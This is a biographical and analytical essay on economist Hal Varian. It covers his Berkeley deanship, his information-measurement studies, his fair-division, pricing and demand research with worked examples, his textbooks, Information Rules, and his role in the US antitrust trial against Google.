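# Hal Varian: from Berkeley economist to chief economist of Google

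## Education, university posts and the move to Google

Hal Ronald Varian (born March 18, 1947, in Wooster, Ohio) is an American economist who was a university professor for more than thirty years before becoming Google's first chief economist. He wrote two standard textbooks and was the founding dean of what is now the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley. He also co-wrote *Information Rules* (1999), a book on business strategy for the network economy, with the economist Carl Shapiro. Varian has since retired from both Berkeley and Google, though many online biographies still call him Google's chief economist.

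Varian's field is microeconomics, the study of how individual buyers, sellers and markets set prices and quantities. Much of his research is in industrial organization, which studies how firms compete and how the structure of a market affects what they charge. By the time he began working with Google, his main subject was information economics, here meaning the study of markets for goods such as software and data, which cost a lot to create and almost nothing to copy.

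The main dates are these. Several of the later ones are less certain than they look in most biographies.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1969 | Bachelor's degree in economics, MIT |
| 1973 | MA in mathematics and PhD in economics, Berkeley; then a teaching post at MIT |
| 1977 | Move to the University of Michigan |
| 1987–1990 | Co-editor of the *American Economic Review* |
| September 1995 | Start as founding dean at Berkeley |
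| 2000–2007 | Monthly column in the *New York Times* |
| May 2002 | Start of consulting for Google |
| 2002 or 2003 | End of the deanship |
| July 2007 | Move from Berkeley to Google |
| 2010 | Retirement from Berkeley |
| 2024 (weak source) | Fabien Curto Millet becomes Google's chief economist |
| August 2025 (weak source) | Retirement from Google |

### Ohio, MIT, Berkeley, Michigan

Varian's grandfather, a farmer in Ohio, once told him that he had been born in the age of the horse and buggy and had lived to watch men walk on the moon. Varian repeated the remark in 2019 on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, to illustrate how much technology can change in one lifetime.

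Varian's doctoral advisers at Berkeley were Daniel McFadden, an econometrician who later won the Nobel prize, and David Gale, a mathematician known for work on matching and games. He wrote his thesis on the theory of fair division. He taught first at MIT and then, for most of two decades, at Michigan, with shorter periods at Stanford, Oxford, Siena and elsewhere.

Varian learned an early lesson about auctions while furnishing his first house in Michigan. He told Cowen the lesson was never to go to the auction with the best goods, because everybody else would be there. An amateur had a better chance of beating the dealers at the second-best auction.

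### A library school under a new name

In 1995 Varian returned to Berkeley to run a school that the university had nearly closed. The fullest account of the school is Buckland's *The Berkeley School of Information* (2024). The school began in 1918 as a set of courses for librarians. In 1974 a campus review called it "a troubled institution in a troubled profession" and urged it to expand into information technology and information services generally. Two years later the School of Librarianship became the School of Library and Information Studies, with Buckland as its dean.

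The change of direction then stalled. The school had no regular full-time dean from the summer of 1983 until Varian arrived twelve years later, and the chancellor's office would not let it replace departing professors until it had one, so the faculty shrank. In early 1993, during a severe campus budget crisis, the university froze admissions just as the school was about to send out its offers.

Buckland recalls that campus leaders, fearing that the Academic Planning Board would decide against the school, quietly moved the question to a separate committee. But the UC Berkeley School of Library and Information Studies' *Report from SLIS Faculty at UC Berkeley* (1993), which the faculty sent to mailing lists that March, reproduces the Board's recommendations, including both the new planning group and the suspension of admissions. The message is better evidence on this point than a thirty-year-old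 memory, though the leaders may well have arranged the outcome privately. The Board also called the field "vital" to the campus and told the group to plan within existing internal resources plus whatever outside money it could find.

The membership list that Van House (1993), in *Update from SLIS at UC Berkeley*, circulated as acting dean includes Buckland, the computer scientist Robert Wilensky and Peter Lyman, then head of the library at the University of Southern California and later Varian's co-author. Buckland took Lyman's selection as a sign that the school would survive, since an administration bent on closure would hardly have invited an independent-minded outsider. The group ended up recommending, in effect, that Berkeley copy the University of Michigan, which had rechartered its own library school as a School of Information. (Varian was a Michigan professor in these years. Buckland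 does not connect the two facts.)

On May 19, 1995, the university's Regents approved the change. The item was headed as the establishment of one school and the disestablishment of another, but by Buckland's reconstruction the Regents voted to amend a single entry in the standing order that lists the professional schools, as in 1976. On July 1 the old school became the School of Information Management and Systems, or SIMS, with the same professors, staff, students and building. Varian joined on September 9 as Founding Dean, though in Buckland's view "there was not really any founding to be done."

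This mattered because the school had inherited eight tenured professors. The administration had apparently promised Varian that he could choose the faculty freely, and in January 1996 the vice chancellor proposed a founding list that left some of the eight out. The Academic Senate, the professors' governing body, rejected it. One of those omitted moved to an administrative post and soon retired. Another, told that the new school had no place for them, appealed, and a Senate committee made a preliminary finding that the school was not new, only reorganized. The chancellor's office settled. Varian's own position was also awkward because, as dean, he wrote to the American Library Association that nothing had changed except the name, hoping to keep the library degree accredited. The association replied that the 1993 freeze on admissions had already ended the accreditation.

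Buckland was involved in these events and wrote a memo supporting the excluded professor, so his charge that the chancellor's office practiced deception calls for some caution. His legal point is stronger because it rests on the wording of the Regents' amendment. Varian's title was "founding dean," and he is still usually described that way. The term fits the hiring and the new curriculum better than the school's legal history.

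SIMS aimed to train "information managers". Students learned techniques for finding, organizing, retrieving, protecting and presenting information, and studied the legal, economic and organizational sides of information systems. Research drew on computer science, social science, cognitive science and law. The school advertised itself as the first in the nation to address the need to manage information better, a claim that seems inconsistent with Michigan's influence on it. It took its present name, the School of Information, in 2006.

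Sources differ slightly on when Varian stepped down as dean. An author biography on the German bookseller Hugendubel's site dates his deanship from 1995 to 2002. Buckland, who was on the faculty throughout, says it ended in 2003. The FCC's *Biography of Hal R. Varian*, for a hearing at the US communications regulator on October 7, 2002, still lists him as dean, along with the Class of 1944 Professorship and posts in the business school and the economics department. Unless that biography was out of date, his term lasted at least into the autumn of 2002. AnnaLee Saxenian became dean in 2004, after two failed searches.

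### "How Much Information?"

The best-known research project of Varian's deanship was an attempt to measure the world's information. In *How Much Information?*, released on October 18, 2000 and funded by the storage company EMC, Lyman and Varian (2000) asked how much storage it would take to keep all the information people produced in a year.

The team looked up how much original material the world had produced around 1999 on four physical media (paper, film, optical discs and magnetic storage) and converted the amounts into terabytes under stated assumptions about compression. The upper estimate, based on the raw published figures, was about 2.1 million terabytes. For the lower estimate, about 0.64 million terabytes, the team tried to remove duplicates. Lyman and Varian rounded this range to between one and two exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), or some 250 megabytes for every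 person alive.

Hard drives account for most of the gap between the two estimates. For desktop computers the upper figure was 766,000 terabytes and the lower one 7,660, a hundred times less, because most of what is on a personal computer is a copy of something on millions of others. Nobody had measured the actual share of copies. Lyman and Varian acknowledged this and printed "[???]" wherever they had made a questionable assumption. They also wrote that individuals produced "over 600 times" as much information as publishers, but their own totals, 740,960 terabytes against 285, give a ratio of about 2,600.

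The broad findings do not depend on such details. Print made up a tiny fraction of the total, which the two took as proof that writing is efficient, not that it is unimportant. Ordinary people had become the main producers of information through their photographs and home videos. The supply of information grew rapidly, but the time Americans spent with all media barely rose, from 3,324 hours a year in 1992 to a projected 3,380 in 2000. A growing share of what people produced therefore went unread and unwatched. This is probably the study's most interesting result for an economist, because it makes attention the scarce good.

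Lyman and Varian (2003) repeated the study with data for 2002 in *How Much Information? 2003*, and Microsoft Research, Intel and Hewlett-Packard joined EMC as sponsors. Like the first study, it estimated how much information passed through telephone, broadcasting and the internet as well as how much people stored. Computerworld reported its main estimate as five exabytes of newly stored information, 92 percent of it on magnetic media. Lyman and Varian had meanwhile found better data and raised their 1999 estimate to between two and three exabytes, so the amount of newly stored information had roughly doubled in three years. The 2002 figure was two and a half to five times the 1999 estimate first published.

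Varian proposed judging information by whether it helps people make better decisions, not by its size in bytes, according to a newspaper story relayed by KDnuggets (2003), a data-mining newsletter. He said he would not repeat the count the next year because he wanted to turn to information that did not yet exist, such as where to find a good plumber. A later three-year program led from UC San Diego took up the counting and aimed to measure both the size and the effects of the growth in information.

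### From consultant to chief economist

Varian started at Google as a consultant in May 2002, according to two official biographies, the European Central Bank's *Hal R. Varian* and the Kansas City Fed's *Hal R. Varian*. He was still a dean and consulted on the side. His biography for the FCC hearing five months later does not mention Google. Many accounts say less precisely that he joined the company as chief economist in 2002.

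Varian, who had been with Google since 2002, moved there full time in 2007. *Career Advice from Hal Varian* (Giberson, 2008), a February 2008 post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, described him as "lately the chief economist at Google" and dated his move from Berkeley to the previous July. His newspaper column also ended in 2007. The post mentions the move only in passing, but it was written within months of the event and fits the other evidence.

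Before joining Google, Varian had worked on the digital libraries initiative, a research program partly funded by the National Science Foundation. He told Cowen that the initiative produced three search engines: Inktomi, Lycos and Google. He also said that PageRank, the method behind Google's search engine, came out of one of its grants. Google's intellectual atmosphere attracted him. He remembered a company of about 300 people, with many creative people but little management, where Eric Schmidt, the chief executive, described his own role as adult supervision.

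The work covered auction design (including the advertising auction that earns most of Google's money), econometrics, finance, corporate strategy and public policy. Varian also hired other economists, and had to choose them differently than a university would. Universities hire assistant professors on their promise, while a company has a particular role to fill and may turn away an outstanding candidate who does not fit it. Google also needed people with better-than-average computing skills, because its data systems were powerful and hard to use.

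Varian remained affiliated with Berkeley for a few more years. The California Council on Science and Technology, on which he sat from 1995 to 2000, dates his retirement from Berkeley to 2010. The Kansas City Fed's 2012 biography lists him as an emeritus professor, so that date should be about right.

### Honors

The FCC biography of 2002 lists Varian's fellowships from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the Econometric Society and the Guggenheim Foundation. He received honorary doctorates from the University of Oulu in Finland in 2002 and the University of Karlsruhe in Germany in 2006. He later became a Distinguished Fellow of the American Economic Association, whose *Hal Varian, Distinguished Fellow 2015* cites his work on pricing, consumer search, public goods and the analysis of demand, and devotes a paragraph to his textbooks.

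### Succession and retirement

Google's chief economist is now Fabien Curto Millet, an Oxford-trained specialist in competition economics who joined the company in 2011. According to the World Economic Forum, he reports to Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet. MIT Sloan's *AI and jobs*, an account of a talk he gave, still identified him as chief economist in October 2026.

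Fabien Curto Millet had succeeded Varian by May 2025, when Pomeroy and Bester (2025) introduced him as Google's chief economist in *Absolutely formidable*. He may have taken over in 2024, but that date comes from a weak source, Wikipedia's unpublished draft article *Draft:Fabien Curto Millet*. The draft also says he was Varian's deputy for several years beforehand.

Varian's retirement from Google is usually dated to August 2025, based on a LinkedIn post about a celebration held that month. There is no particular reason to doubt the date, though the celebration may not have been on his last day of work. If the date is right, Varian stayed at Google for at least three months after giving up the title of chief economist, and accounts that say he held it until he retired are mistaken. His position during those months is unclear.

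The "emeritus" in Varian's biographies refers to his Berkeley professorship in business, economics and information management. He held the emeritus title for more than a decade while still working at Google.

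## Early theory and the two textbooks

Varian's doctoral thesis was about how to divide things fairly, a question economists had mostly neglected. As Varian (2018) observed in *Fairness*, a dictionary entry, political arguments often put distribution ahead of efficiency, while most economic analysis does the reverse.

### Fair division

A division is envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's share to their own. It is efficient if no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. The economist Duncan Foley had proposed absence of envy as a definition of fairness in 1967. The definition is attractive because nobody has to measure happiness or compare one person's with another's. Each person judges all the shares by their own tastes.

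A fixed stock of goods can be divided both efficiently and without envy. Suppose two heirs inherit twelve acres of land and twelve gold coins. Giving everything to one heir is efficient, since any change would hurt that heir, but the other will be envious. Giving each heir six acres and six coins removes the envy, but may be wasteful if one wants to farm and the other wants cash. If they then trade at one coin per acre, the farmer might end up with ten acres and two coins, and the other heir with two acres and ten coins. Both shares are worth twelve coins, so each heir could have chosen the other's share, and neither is envious. If both have traded as much as they want at that price, no further swap would please them both, so the division is also efficient.

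This works less well for a house or a painting, which the heirs can't cut up. Bartkowiak's *Envy-free is fair enough* describes the usual remedy, which is to weaken the condition. Under "envy-freeness up to one good", for example, one heir may envy another as long as removing a single item from the other's share would end the envy. It is also hard to get people to reveal what the goods are really worth to them, as Varian noted in a 1974 article.

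Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proved in 1974 that economies with production may have no division that is both efficient and envy-free. Biswas, in *Distributive Justice and Allocation by the Market*, illustrates the problem with two workers, Robert and the less productive Mary. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each can either work for one hour or rest. Robert would produce $30 of goods and Mary $5. Robert would need at least $20 to make the hour's work worthwhile, and Mary, who minds work less, would need $10. Efficiency then requires Robert to work and Mary to rest. But Robert will envy Mary's rest unless he gets at least $20 more than she does, and Mary will envy Robert's income unless he gets at most $10 more. No transfer of money between them can meet both conditions.

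The difficulty comes from leisure, which is both something people enjoy and the raw material of labor. Kranich (2017), in *Equity in Production Economies with Dedicated Factors*, showed that efficient and envy-free divisions do exist, under standard assumptions, when nobody can consume the inputs directly. (Kranich did not think this rescued the idea, and argued that absence of envy is the wrong notion of fairness for such economies anyway.)

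Varian's own solution was to change what people compare. As Biswas explains, Mary has a complaint only if she would be willing to work hard enough to produce as much as Robert does. With the numbers above, that means six hours of work for Robert's one. Varian also required an equal distribution of any wealth that people start with. Biswas accepts that a standard of fairness should take effort into account, but objects that Varian's may require too much of the less productive person. If Mary would have to work twenty-two hours a day to match Robert and she refuses, it hardly follows that she deserves to be poor. In Biswas's example, every free-market outcome passes Varian's test, so no difference in wages counts as unfair. Varian conceded in 1975 that the definition was conservative. It seems reasonable enough if Robert's skill comes from years of training that Mary chose to skip, but much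 less so if he was born with it.

Varian had not found a better answer by 2019. He told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that "we can solve" the estate problem, but that people hold very different views on how to reward unequal contributions.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin also relied heavily on envy-free division in his theory of equality of resources, published in 1981. The *Editors' Note* introducing Varian's later essay on Dworkin credits the concept to Foley and Varian.

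### Why shops hold sales

Shops often charge different prices for the same item. In earlier theories, some stores were always cheap and others always expensive, and the expensive ones survived by selling to uninformed customers. In *A Model of Sales* (1980), Varian found this implausible because customers would eventually learn which stores were cheap. If each store keeps changing its price, what customers learn soon goes out of date.

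The model has two kinds of shopper. Informed shoppers know every price and go to the cheapest store. Uninformed shoppers pick a store at random and buy if the price is no higher than they are willing to pay. A store would like to charge different buyers different prices for the same good, which is called price discrimination, but at any one moment it has to charge everybody the same.

In a simplified case with two shops and no costs, no single price is stable. There are 50 informed shoppers, each shop has 25 uninformed ones, and nobody will pay more than $10. If both shops charge $10, they split the informed shoppers and earn $500 each. But a shop that cuts its price to $9.99 wins all 50 informed shoppers and earns about $749, so its rival has to respond. If undercutting brings both prices down to $4, each shop earns $200, and either could earn $250 by going back to $10 and selling only to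 its own 25 uninformed customers.

The way out is for each shop to choose its price at random. Let F(p) be the chance that a shop's price is p or lower. A shop charging p always sells to its 25 uninformed customers, and it also gets the 50 informed ones if the other shop is dearer, which happens with probability 1 − F(p). A shop will only be willing to randomize if every price it might charge earns the same profit. At $10 the other shop is certain to be cheaper, so that profit must be $250:

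p(25 + 50(1 − F(p))) = 250

Solving for F gives F(p) = 1.5 − 5/p. The lowest price, where F is zero, is $3.33. Below that, even a shop that sold to all 75 customers would earn less than $250. Half of all prices are below $5. On average the uninformed pay $5.49 and the informed, who always find the cheaper shop, pay $4.51.

In Varian's main model, stores have fixed costs, and new ones open until the expected profit is zero, though a footnote allows for a fixed number of stores, as in the two-shop case here. With many stores, the pattern of prices becomes U-shaped, meaning that stores often charge very high or very low prices and rarely charge middling ones. With two shops, the pattern isn't U-shaped because low prices are the most common. Varian thought the U shape resembled how real stores set prices. Sears and Montgomery Ward sold appliances at the regular price much of the time and sometimes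 cut it by as much as 25 percent, but were rarely seen charging something in between. He fairly called this "casual empiricism", since a store might have other reasons for avoiding small discounts.

Varian also considered what happens when the number of uninformed shoppers grows. They drive up the average price they pay themselves. He concluded that they also lower the price informed shoppers pay, because more stores open and the lowest price among them falls. This second result depends on an error. The formula for the lowest price leaves out a factor equal to the number of stores, and in the paper's own two-store example it gives informed shoppers an average price of 0.31, although no store ever charges less than 0.50. With the factor restored, the average is about 0.61 and rises as the uninformed become more numerous, so in this model they raise the average price for both groups. EconPapers'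 *Details about Hal Varian* lists a one-page item under the same title in the same journal the following year, presumably a correction.

Not everyone can become a careful shopper, either. If all shoppers knew every price, only the cheapest store would have customers, so all stores would have to charge the same price, and the undercutting would start again. In the version where shoppers pay to become informed, some must decide it isn't worth it.

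Varian said in 2019 that the economics of sales had "really found its home on the internet". He told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that some people use search tools to find the lowest price, while others just buy things as they need them. These shoppers match the two groups in the model, but Varian gave no evidence that online prices follow the pattern it predicts.

Cowen asked whether the internet should make people worry more about price discrimination, for instance by retailers like Amazon that hold a lot of data about each customer. Varian thought it "ridiculous" that personalized prices could leave buyers with no benefit, because it is so easy to look elsewhere. Asked what a shopper should do about Amazon, he answered, "Use Google." He argued that a convenient site can charge for its convenience at most what saving a click is worth to the customer. This is a good answer for people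 who search, but the uninformed shoppers in the 1980 model don't. They are protected there because a store has to offer everyone the same price, and personalized pricing would remove that protection.

### Testing choices without a formula

Economists usually assume that consumers buy the best bundle of goods they can afford. To check this, economists had often chosen a formula for demand and fitted it to data. If the fit was poor, they could not easily tell whether the consumer was inconsistent or the formula was wrong. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test the assumption, recover the consumer's preferences and forecast demand without choosing a formula.

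The method uses revealed preference, inferring what people want from what they chose when they could afford other options.

| | Price of apples | Price of bread | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $10 | $8 |

In week 1 the shopper bought the first basket even though the second cost less, so the shopper must prefer the first. In week 2 the shopper bought the second basket when the first was cheaper, which implies the opposite preference. No stable set of preferences, whatever its mathematical form, can produce both choices.

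If the shopper had instead bought 6 apples and 2 loaves in week 1, and 2 apples and 6 loaves in week 2, the choices would be consistent. Each basket would again have cost $10 in the week it was bought, but $14 in the other week, so the shopper would never have chosen one when the other was affordable. With more purchases, the test must also check for longer circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

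Consistent choices also allow forecasts. Suppose that in a third week apples and bread both cost $1 and the same shopper has $8 to spend. Either earlier basket would now cost exactly $8. Buying only one loaf and seven apples would contradict the choice in week 1, when the shopper could have bought that basket for $9 but spent $10 on another. The same reasoning rules out buying fewer than two apples. A shopper who spends the whole $8 consistently must therefore buy between two and six of each. This forecast is only a range, but it requires no assumption about the form of demand.

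The test can be too strict, because one small mistake fails an otherwise consistent shopper. Varian worked on this problem in papers on measurement error (1985) and on measuring how closely someone's choices fit the theory (1990). The inconsistent shopper above, for instance, wasted a fifth of the budget by spending $10 when $8 would have bought a basket the shopper apparently liked better. The test can also be too easy. If a household's income grows so fast that it could not have afforded each year's purchases the year before, its choices can never contradict each other, so it will pass whatever it buys.

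By EconPapers' count in August 2026, the demand paper had 699 citations, against 879 for "A Model of Sales" and 302 for Varian's main article on fairness, "Equity, Envy, and Efficiency". His most cited article on that list, with 1,327 citations, is a 1986 paper on the private provision of public goods. Varian later modeled Google's ad auction with the same kind of inequalities he had used in the demand paper.

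### Two textbooks

Far more people know Varian from his textbooks. *Microeconomic Analysis*, for first-year graduate students, came out in 1978, and its third and latest edition appeared in 1992. According to the blurb in OpenCourser's *Microeconomic Analysis*, that edition added chapters on game theory, oligopoly, asset markets and information economics. *Intermediate Microeconomics*, for undergraduates, followed in 1987 and has been revised many more times. The tenth edition, *Intermediate Microeconomics* by Varian and Melitz (2024), has a new co-author, the Harvard economist Marc Melitz, who had assigned the book to students for nearly two decades.

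The undergraduate book has short chapters on single topics, each about the length of a lecture, and is more rigorous than many of its competitors. It treats a problem as a small model to solve, which the publisher of Varian and Melitz describes as the way most economists work. The publisher also admits that even Melitz's Harvard students struggle with the harder concepts. New editions added current events, and the eighth, Varian's *Intermediate microeconomics* (2010), covered the economic crisis of the time.

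By 2002 the two books had appeared in 11 languages, according to the FCC biography. In a January 2020 ranking, the Open Syllabus Project, which collects college reading lists, placed Varian fourth among the authors that economics courses assign most often. The ranking covers all of an author's works, so it doesn't show how much each textbook contributed.

Varian told Cowen that textbooks were "priced remarkably high" and that he would like them to be cheaper. A friend had told him that having a successful textbook was "like being married to a very wealthy person you don't like much anymore." Each new edition competes with used copies of the last one, so it has to be markedly different, and that gets harder every time.

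### What graduate students need

The graduate book teaches Shephard's lemma, for example. According to the lemma, when a firm produces a given output at the lowest possible cost, the derivative of that cost with respect to an input's price is the amount of that input the firm uses.

Suppose a workshop's output is the square root of its labor hours times its machine hours. Labor costs $4 an hour, machine time costs $1 an hour, and the workshop has to make 100 units. The cheapest way is to use 50 hours of labor and 200 of machine time, for $400. If the wage goes up by one cent, then by the lemma the minimum cost should rise by about 50 cents, one cent for each hour of labor. The exact increase is 49.97 cents.

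The lemma can ignore the workshop's freedom to replace labor with machines because, at the cheapest mix, a small shift from one input to the other saves almost nothing. If it saved more, the workshop would have made it already. The shift does matter when the wage changes a lot. If the wage jumps to $9, keeping the old mix would cost $650, while the new cheapest mix costs $600.

The lemma is useful because an economist who knows how a firm's minimum cost varies with input prices can find how much of each input it uses without solving the production problem again. This is part of duality, the idea that costs and technology are two descriptions of the same thing.

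On *Conversations with Tyler*, Cowen asked Varian whether first-year doctoral students still needed to learn Shephard's lemma and duality. "Absolutely," Varian said. He had chosen the book's contents by thumbing through the *American Economic Review* and listing what a reader had to know. Both topics still came up in the research literature, so they belonged in the book.

Cowen was doubtful. He said many articles in the same journal now relied on stand-alone datasets, with much less of a model behind them, and asked whether a student who didn't know Shephard's lemma would really be lost. Varian cited the debate over whether firms' profit margins have grown, which he said came directly from manipulating the conditions for a firm's best choice, with "a little bit of duality." But he allowed that for some of these things, knowing where to look them up might be enough.

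That concession weakens the argument considerably. The example of profit margins shows that people working on that subject need the lemma, but not that every doctoral student does. Varian's rule for choosing topics also implies that the list should change when the journals do, and the graduate book's last revision was 27 years old when he and Cowen spoke. The better case for the lemma is probably that it takes an afternoon to learn and turns up in unexpected places.

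Varian put what he learned at Google into the undergraduate book, because he revised it more often. He added material on auctions, including the ones that sell online ads, partly to show students that companies use this theory to trade billions of dollars' worth of assets. He also added a chapter on behavioral economics, which studies how people's decisions depart from the textbook ideal. He told Cowen that working in business had made him more sympathetic to that field, because he had seen consumers struggle with saving, self-control and complexity. He thought both textbooks were more exact than real life required, and that a company setting a price would probably end up with a blend of the textbook and behavioral views.

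## Information Rules and the Google antitrust trial

In the late 1990s, Shapiro and Varian wrote *Information Rules* for managers. The book argued that principles economists had long applied to older industries also explained the new markets for software, music and websites, and it turned those principles into advice for firms. Many people at the time thought the internet had made ordinary economics obsolete. Shapiro had run the economics side of the US Justice Department's antitrust division in the mid-1990s, and the department later called Varian as a witness in its antitrust case against Google.

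### Costly to make, cheap to copy

Nearly all the cost of an information good goes into the first copy, which makes it hard to set a price by adding a margin to cost. If a company spends $1 million compiling a directory, the cost per copy is $100 with 10,000 buyers and $10 with 100,000. That cost depends on how many people buy, which depends on the price.

Competition is a bigger danger. If a rival compiles the same directory, each company can win the other's customers by charging slightly less. Both have reason to keep cutting prices, because any sale above zero brings in money and neither can recover its million by quitting. Shapiro and Varian's example was telephone directories on CD, whose price fell from thousands of dollars a disc to about twenty once several companies were selling the same numbers. They advised firms to differentiate their products and to set prices by how much customers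 value them.

Cheap copying does not guarantee low prices, though. On Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asked why electronic journals still cost so much. Varian answered that libraries pay for them, rather than the professors and students who read them, and that librarians care more about supplying useful material than about resisting the price. He expected competition to bring prices down, and mentioned four reasonably priced journals that the American Economic Association had started.

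### Versioning

Customers differ in how much they will pay, but a seller usually can't tell which ones would pay more. Versioning means selling an information good at several levels of quality so that buyers sort themselves by willingness to pay. It is a form of price discrimination, like the sales in Varian's 1980 model, but here buyers separate by the quality they choose.

In an invented example, a software company has 40 professional customers and 100 casual ones, and copies cost it nothing. The table shows the most each customer would pay.

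| | Customers | Full version | Basic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 40 | $100 | $50 |
| Casual users | 100 | $30 | $25 |

If the company sells only the full version, it can charge $100 and earn $4,000 from the professionals, or charge $30 and earn $4,200 from everybody. If it also offers the basic version at $25, a professional who buys basic gains $25, because that version is worth $50 to them. The full version has to offer at least as good a deal, so the company can charge no more than $75 for it. It then earns $3,000 from professionals and $2,500 from casual users, or $5,500 in all.

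The company could earn more by making the basic version worse. Suppose it removes a feature that matters mostly to professionals, so that basic is now worth $35 to them and $23 to casual users. It can then sell basic for $23 and raise the price of the full version to $88, for a total of $5,820. IBM once sold a cheaper laser printer that was essentially its standard model with an added chip to slow it down. Shapiro and Varian recommended designing the best version first and then removing features to make the others. They also suggested that a firm unsure how many versions to sell should try three, because many people avoid extremes and pick the middle one.

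Whether customers benefit from versioning depends on what the company would have done without it. In the first example, it would have sold everyone the full version for $30. Versioning makes professionals pay $45 more and gives casual users a worse product at a price that leaves them no gain. But if there had been only 80 casual users, the company would have earned more by charging $100 and selling only to professionals. In that case, versioning brings in 80 new buyers and saves each professional $25.

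### Switching costs and lock-in

A switching cost is the money or effort it takes a customer to change supplier. An office that changes its accounting program, for example, has to retrain its staff and convert its files. If switching costs are too high to make leaving worthwhile, the customer is locked in.

Shapiro and Varian gave a rule for what such a customer is worth. If two products are equally good and cost the same to supply, the current supplier's profit from a customer can be as high as the total cost of switching, including any cost to the new supplier. Suppose changing programs would cost the office $80 and setting up the account would cost the new supplier $20. The new supplier would have to offer $80 off to win the office and spend another $20 itself, so the old one can collect up to $100 above its costs before a rival can profitably take the customer away.

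A supplier that foresees this profit will give up some of it in discounts to win the customer. So lock-in is less harmful when several suppliers compete at the start. Shapiro and Varian told buyers to bargain hard before committing and, where possible, to keep a second supplier. They told sellers to invest in gaining customers early, and then to encourage habits and purchases that would make leaving expensive.

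### Network effects and standards

A product has a network effect when its value to each user rises with the number of other users. Going from ten telephone users to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190, though this overstates the gain in value, since few people want to call everybody. The effect can also be indirect. A popular operating system attracts more programs, which make it more attractive to the next buyer. With either kind of effect, a small lead can grow until nearly everyone uses one system.

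Customers therefore care about which product other people will choose. Shapiro and Varian advised a firm competing to set a technical standard to move early, find allies and convince the public that it would win, because that belief could lead customers to choose its product. The firm also had to decide how much of its technology to share. If it kept control, it might hold 80 percent of a $100 million market, or $80 million. If it opened the technology to others, its share might fall to 20 percent, but that would be worth $100 million if the market grew to $500 million.

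In 2019 Cowen asked Varian what he would revise in the book. Varian chose operating systems, where he and Shapiro had expected the market to move toward a single winner. "We use, daily, five different operating systems easily," he said, although he listed six: iOS, macOS, Linux, Windows, Chrome OS and Android. People had found ways to make the systems work together, and their interfaces had become more alike, so the choice of system mattered less than it had twenty years earlier.

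The forecast was wrong, but the theory holds up fairly well. Network effects push everyone onto one system mainly when the systems can't work together, and *Information Rules* has a chapter on cooperation and compatibility. Varian's list also mixes phones with computers, and the phone market did shrink to two main systems.

These forces matter for antitrust policy as well as for strategy. In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, a review he wrote for the Kansas City Fed shortly before he began advising Google, Varian concluded that most of them tend to leave technology industries with fewer firms.

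### The July 2003 memo

In 2003 Microsoft was planning to build web search into Windows. Varian, then a Berkeley professor consulting for Google, warned Google's senior executives that the plan "poses a serious threat" in a July memo reported by The Japan Times (2023). He wrote that Google had mostly judged product ideas by their technology, their value to users and their potential revenue. A superior product should remain the top consideration, he wrote, but "we should also consider entry barriers, switching costs, and intellectual property when prioritizing products."

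The concepts that the memo and the book share are standard in industrial organization, so the overlap doesn't show that Varian drew one from the other. Shapiro and Varian wrote the book for firms of every size, while in the memo Varian called Google "a dominant player" that was trying "to discourage entry by a potential competitor." US antitrust law is stricter with dominant firms, so a long exclusive contract that would be harmless if a newcomer signed it may be illegal for a monopolist.

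Varian was aware of the risk and told the executives to be careful about what they said in public and in private, and to avoid phrases like "cutting off the air supply." That phrase had become notorious in the government's case against Microsoft, where a witness said a Microsoft executive had used it about the browser company Netscape.

The memo came out on September 12, 2023, when the Justice Department opened its search monopoly trial against Google by calling Varian as its first witness. Gizmodo reported that government lawyers also cited emails in which he remarked on how useful it would be to make switching to Bing difficult. Those emails must be later than the memo, since Microsoft launched Bing in 2009. Wiseman (2023) reported in *Former Googler testifies under DOJ grilling that his priority was default status* that the lawyers asked Varian on the second day how Google used data on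 people's clicks.

### "Query share"

In October 2009, Varian asked a colleague, Penny Chu, to write "query share" instead of "market share." She replied that she already avoided the word "market," which was "the one big thing I remember from all that Legal training." Some accounts of the trial say that he gave Google's staff a broader instruction to avoid a list of words, including "lock in" and "network effects." In its proposed findings, however, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) took the instruction to avoid discussing "scale" and "network effects" from training slides that Google prepared for its search team in 2011, and it did not attribute the slides to Varian.

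Lock-in comes up in Google's *Five Rules of Thumb* (2023), a guide to written communication that became a trial exhibit. The guide told employees that users should be free to switch and that "we don't lock anyone in."

The government treated all this as one long effort to keep evidence out of writing, with the 2003 memo as the earliest example. It grouped the advice on wording with Google employees' practice of copying lawyers on emails when they wanted no legal advice, and with Google's practice of letting some chats be deleted automatically after 24 hours. Varian agreed on the stand that he had warned people at Google to communicate carefully.

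Google explained to its employees that courts and regulators could demand almost any document, and that people might misread careless phrases. It also told them that "market share" was unreliable because it assumed somebody had already defined the market. Varian's September 2020 correspondence with an outside consultant, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) posted with the trial exhibits, contains an economic version of this objection. The argument was that a market normally involves payment, and people pay nothing to search, so the only market is the one for search advertising. Radio mergers offered a precedent, since regulators had looked at competition for advertisers, not for listeners.

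This argument has merit, but it leaves out the possibility that a free search engine without serious rivals may let quality or privacy slip. The government cited privacy improvements that Google considered in 2019 and did not adopt, partly, it said, because a popular private mode could have cost billions of dollars in revenue. The economic argument also doesn't explain the warning in 2003, which Varian himself attributed to antitrust. But lawyers at any large company would probably have given the same warning, so it proves little about whether Google broke the law.

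### Are searchers locked in?

Switching from Google to another search engine takes a few seconds. In *The Role of Switching Costs in Antitrust Analysis*, Edlin and Harris (2013) compared this with leaving Windows in the 1990s, which was far harder, and concluded that any monopoly case against Google Search would have to be very different from the Microsoft case. They also found that Google had not tried to manipulate switching costs. They disclosed that Google paid for their research and that Varian commented on it, but the comparison with Windows is still convincing.

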